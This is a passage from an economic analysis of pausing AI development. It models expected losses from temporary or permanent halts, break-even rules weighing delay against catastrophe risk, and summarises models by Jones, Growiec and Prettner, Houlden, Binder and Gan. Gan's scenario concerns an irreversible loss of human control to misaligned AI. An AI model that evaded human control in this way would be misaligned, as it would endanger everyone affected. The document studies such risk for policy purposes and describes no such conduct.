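Let p be the chance that the benefits never arrive, and let L be the loss if the halt ends as planned. The expected loss is

(1 − p) × L + p × W.

In the earlier example, where W is 3,333 units and a one-year shift loses 163, a 5 percent chance that the benefits never come raised the expected loss to 321. More than half of that loss comes from the possible permanent halt. At a chance of about 4.7 percent, the halt and the one-year shift would contribute equally.

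A temporary halt can lose nearly as much as a permanent one. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a 20-year delay loses 2,107 units, almost two thirds of W.

| Chance that the halt doesn't end after one year | Expected loss if it then lasts 20 years in total | Expected loss if it never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 163 | 163 |
| 1% | 182 | 194 |
| 5% | 260 | 321 |
| 10% | 357 | 480 |
| 20% | 551 | 797 |
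| 50% | 1,135 | 1,748 |

Two people who agree on the loss from a one-year pause could thus reach totals that differ by a factor of more than four if one puts the chance of permanence at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. Historical cases can't narrow that range much. Showing the total for several values of p is more honest than giving a single total that relies on one guess.

For a halt with no planned end, the analyst can estimate how likely it is to end in any given year. Wesseler and Zilberman model India's decision on Golden Rice in this way, with a constant rate h of 0.1 a year, so that the average wait is ten years. If the whole stream simply shifts, the expected loss is

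W × r / (r + h).

If W is 3,333 and the discount rate r is 5 percent, a halt that ends at a rate of 0.1 a year lasts 10 years on average and has an expected loss of 1,111 units. If the rate is 0.02, the average wait is 50 years and the expected loss is 2,381 units.

A halt that lasts exactly ten years loses 1,312, somewhat more than a halt of uncertain length that averages ten years. Because of discounting, another decade added to a forty-year halt loses little in present value, so the extra loss from long halts doesn't fully offset the loss avoided in short ones. But the formula assumes that a halt is as likely to end in its thirtieth year as in its first. If people get used to living without advanced AI, the chance of a halt ending falls over time and the formula understates the loss.

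The benefits might also never come even without a pause. A serious accident could lead frightened governments to ban AI permanently, much as Fukushima led Germany to shut reactors. Suppose the chance of losing the benefits permanently is 3 percent without a pause, because of such a ban, and 5 percent with one. The expected loss from the pause is then 221 units, not 321. If the pause prevented enough accidents to lower the chance of permanent loss from 8 to 5 percent, the expected loss would be 54. An analyst should therefore count only the pause's effect on that chance.

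### Making a halt easier to end

Several features could lower the chance that a temporary halt becomes permanent, though the evidence for them consists of individual cases.

- An expiry date ends the halt unless lawmakers vote to extend it, so supporters of an extension have to win a vote instead of merely blocking one. It doesn't guarantee an end. The US drug fee programme expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time since 1992. Germany's three-month limit didn't bring its oldest reactors back.
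- Conditions for resuming help if companies can meet them and outsiders can check the result. Italians regained ChatGPT after OpenAI addressed specific privacy concerns, and biologists resumed gene experiments once they had agreed how to contain them. A demand for proof of complete safety could have the opposite effect, because nobody may be able to meet it.
- A clear legal procedure, with a deadline for appeals, reduces the risk of a second halt after the first. In the Philippines, Golden Rice had held its permit for almost three years when the court revoked it.
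- Narrow limits on what has to stop leave fewer people without benefits if the halt drags on. Companies could keep selling existing models, and medical research could continue with specialised systems.
- Paid work during the halt, such as safety research and customer service, keeps researchers and investors in the field, which matters if money is more likely than law to prevent a restart.

We can't conclude from these cases that short deadlines and achievable conditions caused halts to end, because governments may set them mainly when they already want a technology back. Golden Rice and German reactors might have had the same outcomes under better procedures, because many voters and campaigners opposed the technologies themselves.

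An expiry date and clear conditions could be valuable even if they only modestly reduced the chance that a pause becomes permanent. If they lowered it from 5 to 2 percent, the expected loss from the one-year pause would fall from 321 to 226 units. That reduction of 95 units is more than half the loss from the planned year alone. But a fixed end date also allows work to resume while the safety problem is still unsolved, so a government that wants to guard against both risks needs a way to extend the halt for a stated reason and a limited time.

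## Set the cost of delay against the risk it removes

Losing a few percent of AI's benefits to a delay is worthwhile if the delay prevents a likely disaster, but not if it prevents nothing. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the chance of catastrophe both with and without the delay.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and p' the chance after a delay of D years. Suppose the catastrophe would destroy the whole benefit stream. Without the delay, the stream has an expected value of (1 − p) × W. With the delay it is more likely to survive but arrives late, so it is worth (1 − p') × exp(−rD) × W. If the delay also leaves benefits lower for good by a share k, that value shrinks by a further factor of 1 − k. W appears on both sides and cancels, so the delay pays when

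(1 − p') × exp(−rD) × (1 − k) > 1 − p.

With a 10 percent risk, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below the figure in the table.

| Discount rate | No level loss | 5 percent level loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 5.2% |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of waiting has to remove more than a quarter of the risk, or more than three quarters if it also causes the level loss. At 0.1 percent, lowering the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point is enough. But a low discount rate doesn't shrink a level loss, so a delay that causes one would still have to remove almost half of the risk. A patient person who expects a level loss should therefore require a larger reduction in risk from a pause than an impatient person who expects only a shift in timing.

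The rule works for any loss L. The delay pays when

(p − p') / (1 − p') > L / W.

In the earlier example of a growing stream worth 3,333 units, a pause eliminates the first year's benefits. To be worthwhile, it has to lower a 10 percent risk to 7.3 percent if benefits fully catch up, 5.4 percent if the whole stream arrives a year later, and 2.4 percent if benefits return but stay 5 percent lower. If the benefits never come, no reduction in risk is enough. In the rule, a 5 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent has the same effect as a lasting 5 percent loss of benefits.

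The rule also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 3 percent, removing a 10 percent risk entirely justifies a delay of at most 3.5 years, or 1.8 years if the delay also permanently lowers the benefits by 5 percent. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the limits are 105 and 54 years.

A higher initial risk makes a delay easier to justify. At a 3 percent discount rate, a one-year delay has to lower a 10 percent risk by 2.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is 50 percent, a reduction of 1.5 points is enough, because there was already an even chance that the delayed benefits would never arrive. If the risk is below 3 percent, even removing all of it wouldn't justify a one-year delay.

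### What else a catastrophe destroys

The rule counts only AI's benefits. That is reasonable if an accident leads governments to ban AI and people otherwise live as before. But human extinction would also destroy the welfare people would have had without AI, which makes the case for delay stronger.

Let B be the present value of that welfare, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same every year, forever. If the danger comes when developers launch the new system, people keep their present lives while they wait. The delay then pays when

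B × (1 − exp(−rD)) + (1 − p') × exp(−rD) × (B + (1 − k) × W) > (1 − p) × (B + W).

The first term is the welfare people have during the wait. The rest compares what they can expect from a later, safer launch with what they can expect from an immediate one. For a 10 percent risk and a one-year delay, the risk has to fall below these levels:

| Value of life without AI | r = 3%, no level loss | r = 3%, 5% level loss | r = 0.1%, no level loss | r = 0.1%, 5% level loss |
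|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 7.3% | 2.4% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| Equal to AI's benefits | 8.8% | 6.4% | 9.96% | 7.7% |
| Six times AI's benefits | 9.9% | 9.2% | 9.996% | 9.3% |

The last row matches Jones's calibration, in which a year of life at today's US standard is worth 6 units and unlimited wealth adds 1. For someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives, reducing risk by less than one percentage point would then justify a delay, even with a 5 percent level loss. If AI also doubled lifespans, as in Jones's second model, its benefits would be worth a little under half as much as life without it, and the thresholds would fall between those in the last two rows.

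The more someone expects to gain from AI, the larger the reduction in risk they should require before accepting a delay. An analyst who leaves out the value of life without AI treats extinction as no worse than never having AI. This omission favours haste, and in the second column of the table it changes the answer from 9.2 to 2.4 percent.

### Tolerable risk if the alternative is never

Jones asks how much risk people should accept for AI's benefits if they would otherwise never have them. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, and each year also brings a fixed risk of extinction. People choose how long to run it and then live forever at the level they have reached. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

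growth rate / yearly risk > value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption, currently 6 for the average American. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the left side is only 5, and people should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, the left side is 10, and they should run it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. With a curvature of 2, that takes four and a half years, raises consumption by 57 percent and brings a 4 percent risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the risk is about one in three.

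Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. The model also shows why rich and poor people may disagree about AI. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, so they would run the AI for a while even at the 2 percent risk.

In his second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI is better than never having it.

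| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or more, replacing fast growth with unlimited wealth hardly changes the tolerable risk, while longer lives raise it greatly. Discounting the future less can lower or raise it. With a curvature of 2, discounting much less lowers the tolerable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because people care more about what extinction would destroy. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would live longer. Part of that rise comes from a faster-growing population. In another example, with births fixed and lifespans doubled, Jones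 finds a limit of 50 percent.

These figures compare adopting AI with never having it, so it would be a mistake to use them as safety standards for launching it now. With a curvature of 2, 10 percent growth and no change in the death rate, the limit is 4.9 percent, so adopting AI at a 4 percent risk is better than never having it. But waiting a year is better still if it lowers the risk to below 3.88 percent. If the wait also left AI's benefits 5 percent lower for good, a fall to 3.65 percent would be enough to justify it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and only then apply a calculation like his.

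Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare building advanced AI with never building it, but find a much lower limit on acceptable risk. With a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the limit is 0.28 percent. In their model, certain extinction is acceptable only if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. The two results are closely related because, at a 3 percent discount rate, the years after that date carry about 0.28 percent of the total weight.

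The limit is low mainly because of how they value life. Their model sets welfare to zero at the subsistence level, and their published figures correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 1.5, people already have 99.5 percent of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The two papers therefore differ partly in how much they assume people today would gain from being richer, which is a separate question from AI safety.

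If the choice is between AI now and never, a risk above their limit is a reason to give up AI, but if a delay would only postpone the benefits, that risk is a reason to wait until it falls.

### Extinction risk and impatience

A threat of extinction can also affect the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a purely selfish person as discounting the future at roughly m + M, where m is the yearly chance of their own death and M is the yearly chance of human extinction. It makes no difference to them which one kills them. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants subtracts the birth rate, because new family members replace those who die. If the family stays the same size, only M remains, because births can't make up for extinction.

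Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it, because they expect to have less future to protect. This is true of some investments. Suppose each year humanity survives is worth 1 unit, and people discount future years at 1 percent for reasons other than extinction. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, the future is worth 50 units, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 2.6 units. If the risk is 5 percent, the future is worth 16.7 units, and the same cut adds only 0.3.

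But a measure that removed the whole risk would add 50 units in the first case and 83 in the second. So whether a greater threat weakens the case for acting depends on how much of it people can remove. The paradox also doesn't apply to a single danger at launch, because under the break-even rule, delay becomes easier to justify as that danger grows.

The paper doesn't include a slowdown, so it makes no assumption about whether one would postpone benefits or permanently lower them. Someone weighing a delay should include only background extinction risks, such as nuclear war, in the discount rate r, because p and p' already cover the risk from AI. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year hardly matters to someone who already discounts at 3 percent, but it doubles the loss from a short postponement for someone who discounts at 0.1 percent. It doesn't change the percentage lost if benefits are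 permanently lower.

### A six-month pause

In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden extends the first of Jones's models to a six-month pause. While AI runs, the economy grows by 30 percent a year, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent without a pause. The economy grows by 2 percent a year during the pause and after people switch the AI off. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and people then choose how long to run the AI.

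The pause changes welfare by between a loss of about 0.4 percent and a gain of 3.27 percent, with a loss in most cases. It helps only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Because people can run the AI for as long as they like afterwards, the pause only postpones the growth from AI, and the loss from delay comes from discounting.

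Even in the most favourable case, a permanent fall in welfare of about 3.2 percent would cancel the gain. A halt that never ended would also do far more harm than the planned pause. In Jones's original model, with a curvature of 2 and the same growth and risk, never running the AI loses about 7 percent of welfare.

Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting cut the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. The published table suggested that pausing at all was worthwhile only if risk fell fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden added a note that the code behind this table contained an error. The code had picked the best choice among similar options instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in further cases. The old table is still in the post, but it isn't reliable evidence that pauses are rarely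 worthwhile. The correction doesn't affect the six-month results.

Houlden warns that time alone is unlikely to make AI safer and says a pause should come with investment in safety research. If nobody did the research, the pause would cause the full harm of delay without the assumed reduction in risk.

### When to stop waiting

The break-even rule can be applied again at the end of every wait. Suppose the risk falls at a continuous rate s. Waiting slightly longer then removes risk at a rate of s × p a year, while postponing the benefits costs r × (1 − p). The two are equal when

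p = r / (r + s).

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it falls below.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of waiting with the risk that waiting removes. In its example, each year of waiting carries a 0.1 percent chance that something else wipes out humanity first. If the risk from deploying AI falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until that risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this would take about 38 years.

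With a discount rate of 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the threshold would be 22 percent and the wait about eight years. Adding the 2.5 percent yearly death rate from Bostrom's models of people alive today would raise the threshold to 34 percent. Three people who agree completely about the danger of AI and the pace of safety research could therefore recommend very different launch dates.

Binder's example assumes that delay gives humanity the same future later, provided it survives the wait. A one-time permanent loss at the start of a pause could make the pause not worth starting, but it wouldn't change when to end it, because the loss would already have happened. A loss that grew with the wait would be a reason to end the pause sooner. If each year of waiting permanently removed another 1 percent of AI's benefits, or brought a 1 percent chance that they never came, the threshold at a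 3 percent discount rate would rise from 22 to 28 percent.

Including life without AI lowers the threshold. If that life provides constant welfare, the threshold becomes

p = r / (r + s) × W / (B + W).

If AI's benefits and life without AI are equally valuable, the threshold at a 3 percent discount rate falls from 22 to 11 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 percent rises to about 14 years. If safety research stops making progress, s is zero and the question becomes the one Jones asks, whether to launch AI or never have it. The threshold is then W / (B + W), the highest risk at which launching is better.

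### A year of safety research

In these models, risk falls over time at an assumed rate. Gan instead models the safety research that lowers the risk. Following the AI Futures Project, he puts the probability of catastrophe, in his scenario an irreversible loss of human control over AI, at 75 percent over 18 months of full-speed development.

Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard H. The corresponding probability is 1 − exp(−H), so 75 percent means an H of 1.386. Gan assumes that each month in which 5 percent of the company's compute goes to safety research reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. Gan chose this rate to match another AI Futures Project judgment, that a cap on risk with outside assessors could lower the probability to about 40 percent.

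Now suppose the company stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves that compute to safety, raising safety's share from 5 to 55 percent. Because returns diminish, knowledge grows only about 2.2 times as fast, but by the end of the year it removes 89 percent of later danger, which lowers H from 1.386 to 0.149. Keeping the first model in use during the pause adds only 0.011, because that model is still fairly weak. The total of 0.160 gives a probability of 15 percent.

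After the pause, the company follows the same path it would have followed without it, using a smaller share of its larger stock of compute. Every milestone shifts later by exactly a year. In the break-even rule with a 3 percent discount rate, the pause raises the left side from 0.25 at full speed to 0.83. The pause would be worth it even if it permanently lowered AI's benefits by almost 70 percent.

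So with Gan's numbers, it hardly matters whether benefits catch up, shift or stay somewhat lower, but it matters much more when the risk is lower. Gan notes that one group of forecasters puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Suppose safety research removes the same share of the hazard in each case.

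| Risk at full speed | Risk after the 12-month pause | Largest level loss at which the pause pays |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 70% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and expects a 5 percent level loss would reject the pause under this rule, even though it removes almost nine tenths of the risk. If there is no level loss, the last column also shows the highest chance of a permanent halt at which the pause is worthwhile.

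Gan says his inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research were half as productive as he assumes and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, the same pause would leave a risk of about 38 percent. If the research achieved nothing, the company would follow the same path a year later and face all the original danger, plus a little more from the wait.

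Catching up after a pause can change the risk as well as the cost of delay. The company could return to its usual research share and use its extra compute to move faster. In Gan's scenario, with this catch-up, even a 12-month pause that produced no safety knowledge would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points if it came at the start, because the company would spend less time with dangerous models. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after month 12.8, because the company would hold a more dangerous model for a year. But the benefit of moving faster disappears if hurried development is itself more dangerous.

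The best time to pause depends on whether safety research gets more productive. If its productivity stays constant, it is best to pause at the start, before the danger grows. Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. If research on the strongest models is three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, it is slightly better to wait until month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Bostrom's case for a late pause relies on a much larger improvement in safety research once the system exists.

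### What customers give up

The 12-month pause lowers the total risk but doesn't keep it low in every month. Gan also considers a regulator who wants to promise both to limit the danger across three companies to about 5 percent a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year.

Without safety research, operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the company devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

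If a regulator keeps the limit on danger but gives up the deadline, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is, so an analyst can't estimate it from the rule's wording alone. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down just enough to meet the limit is up to 12 months late if safety research is as productive as assumed. The delay is 25 months if the research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

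Under one policy, the company uses all its compute for safety in the first year, then follows its original development path and puts all spare compute into safety. This policy fulfills both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

Customers get nothing until month 30. They lose all of the services they would have had in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year loss is proportionally smaller because services grow quickly. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years. After month 30, customers catch up, getting the same services they would have had by then without the delay.

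The loss would be much greater if services did not fully return to their original path. In Gan's scenario, the monthly value of services doubles every year after the final milestone. Customers would lose about half of the five-year value if services stayed a year behind, about 17 percent if services returned to a level 5 percent below the original path, and all of it if services never came back.

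The loss is smaller if the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. The policy of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then gives customers 39 percent of compute. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and 52 percent of the two-year value, and the risk is 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable, because it would let a regulator protect people with a smaller loss.

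Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately. A rough way to combine them is to multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the share of services that customers keep. Over five years, this gives 0.92 × 0.87, or 0.80, for the strict policy, compared with 0.25 at full speed. Over two years, the strict policy scores zero, and full speed looks better. A company or politician who counts only the next two years could therefore reject a policy that is far better for customers over five. The calculation also leaves out everything a catastrophe would destroy besides AI services, which is another reason to accept the delay.

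### Learning before an irreversible step

Delay can also be valuable because it gives people a chance to find out whether AI is dangerous before they take a step they can't undo. As Jones summarises their work, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible. Gan cites a related result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who show that a speed limit that adapts as people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever form the learning takes.

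Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system would kill everyone if launched and a 90 percent chance that it is safe. A year of testing will show which is true. Testing doesn't make the system safer, but if the system turns out to be deadly, people can decide never to launch it.

The simple break-even rule gives no credit for this. Either way, people get AI's benefits with a probability of 90 percent, and testing only makes them late. The value of testing appears once the analyst includes life without AI, because people keep that life if they cancel the launch. Testing then pays when

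p × B > (1 − p) × (1 − exp(−rD) × (1 − k)) × W.

Testing is worthwhile if the expected value of the lives it saves exceeds the expected loss from delaying a safe system. With a 10 percent risk, a one-year test and a 3 percent discount rate, this holds if life without AI is worth at least 27 percent as much as AI's benefits. If the delay also permanently reduces those benefits by 5 percent, the threshold rises to 70 percent.

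Real tests make mistakes. Suppose B and W are each worth 1 unit and there is no level loss. Launching immediately has an expected value of 1.80 units, and a perfect test raises that to 1.87. If the test detects only 80 percent of deadly systems and wrongly rejects 5 percent of safe ones, the value is 1.81, so testing is barely worthwhile. If it instead wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe systems, the value falls to 1.77, and launching without testing is better.

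False alarms do so much harm here because they make people give up a safe system forever. If developers can examine a rejected system, fix any fault and test it again, a false alarm only adds delay.
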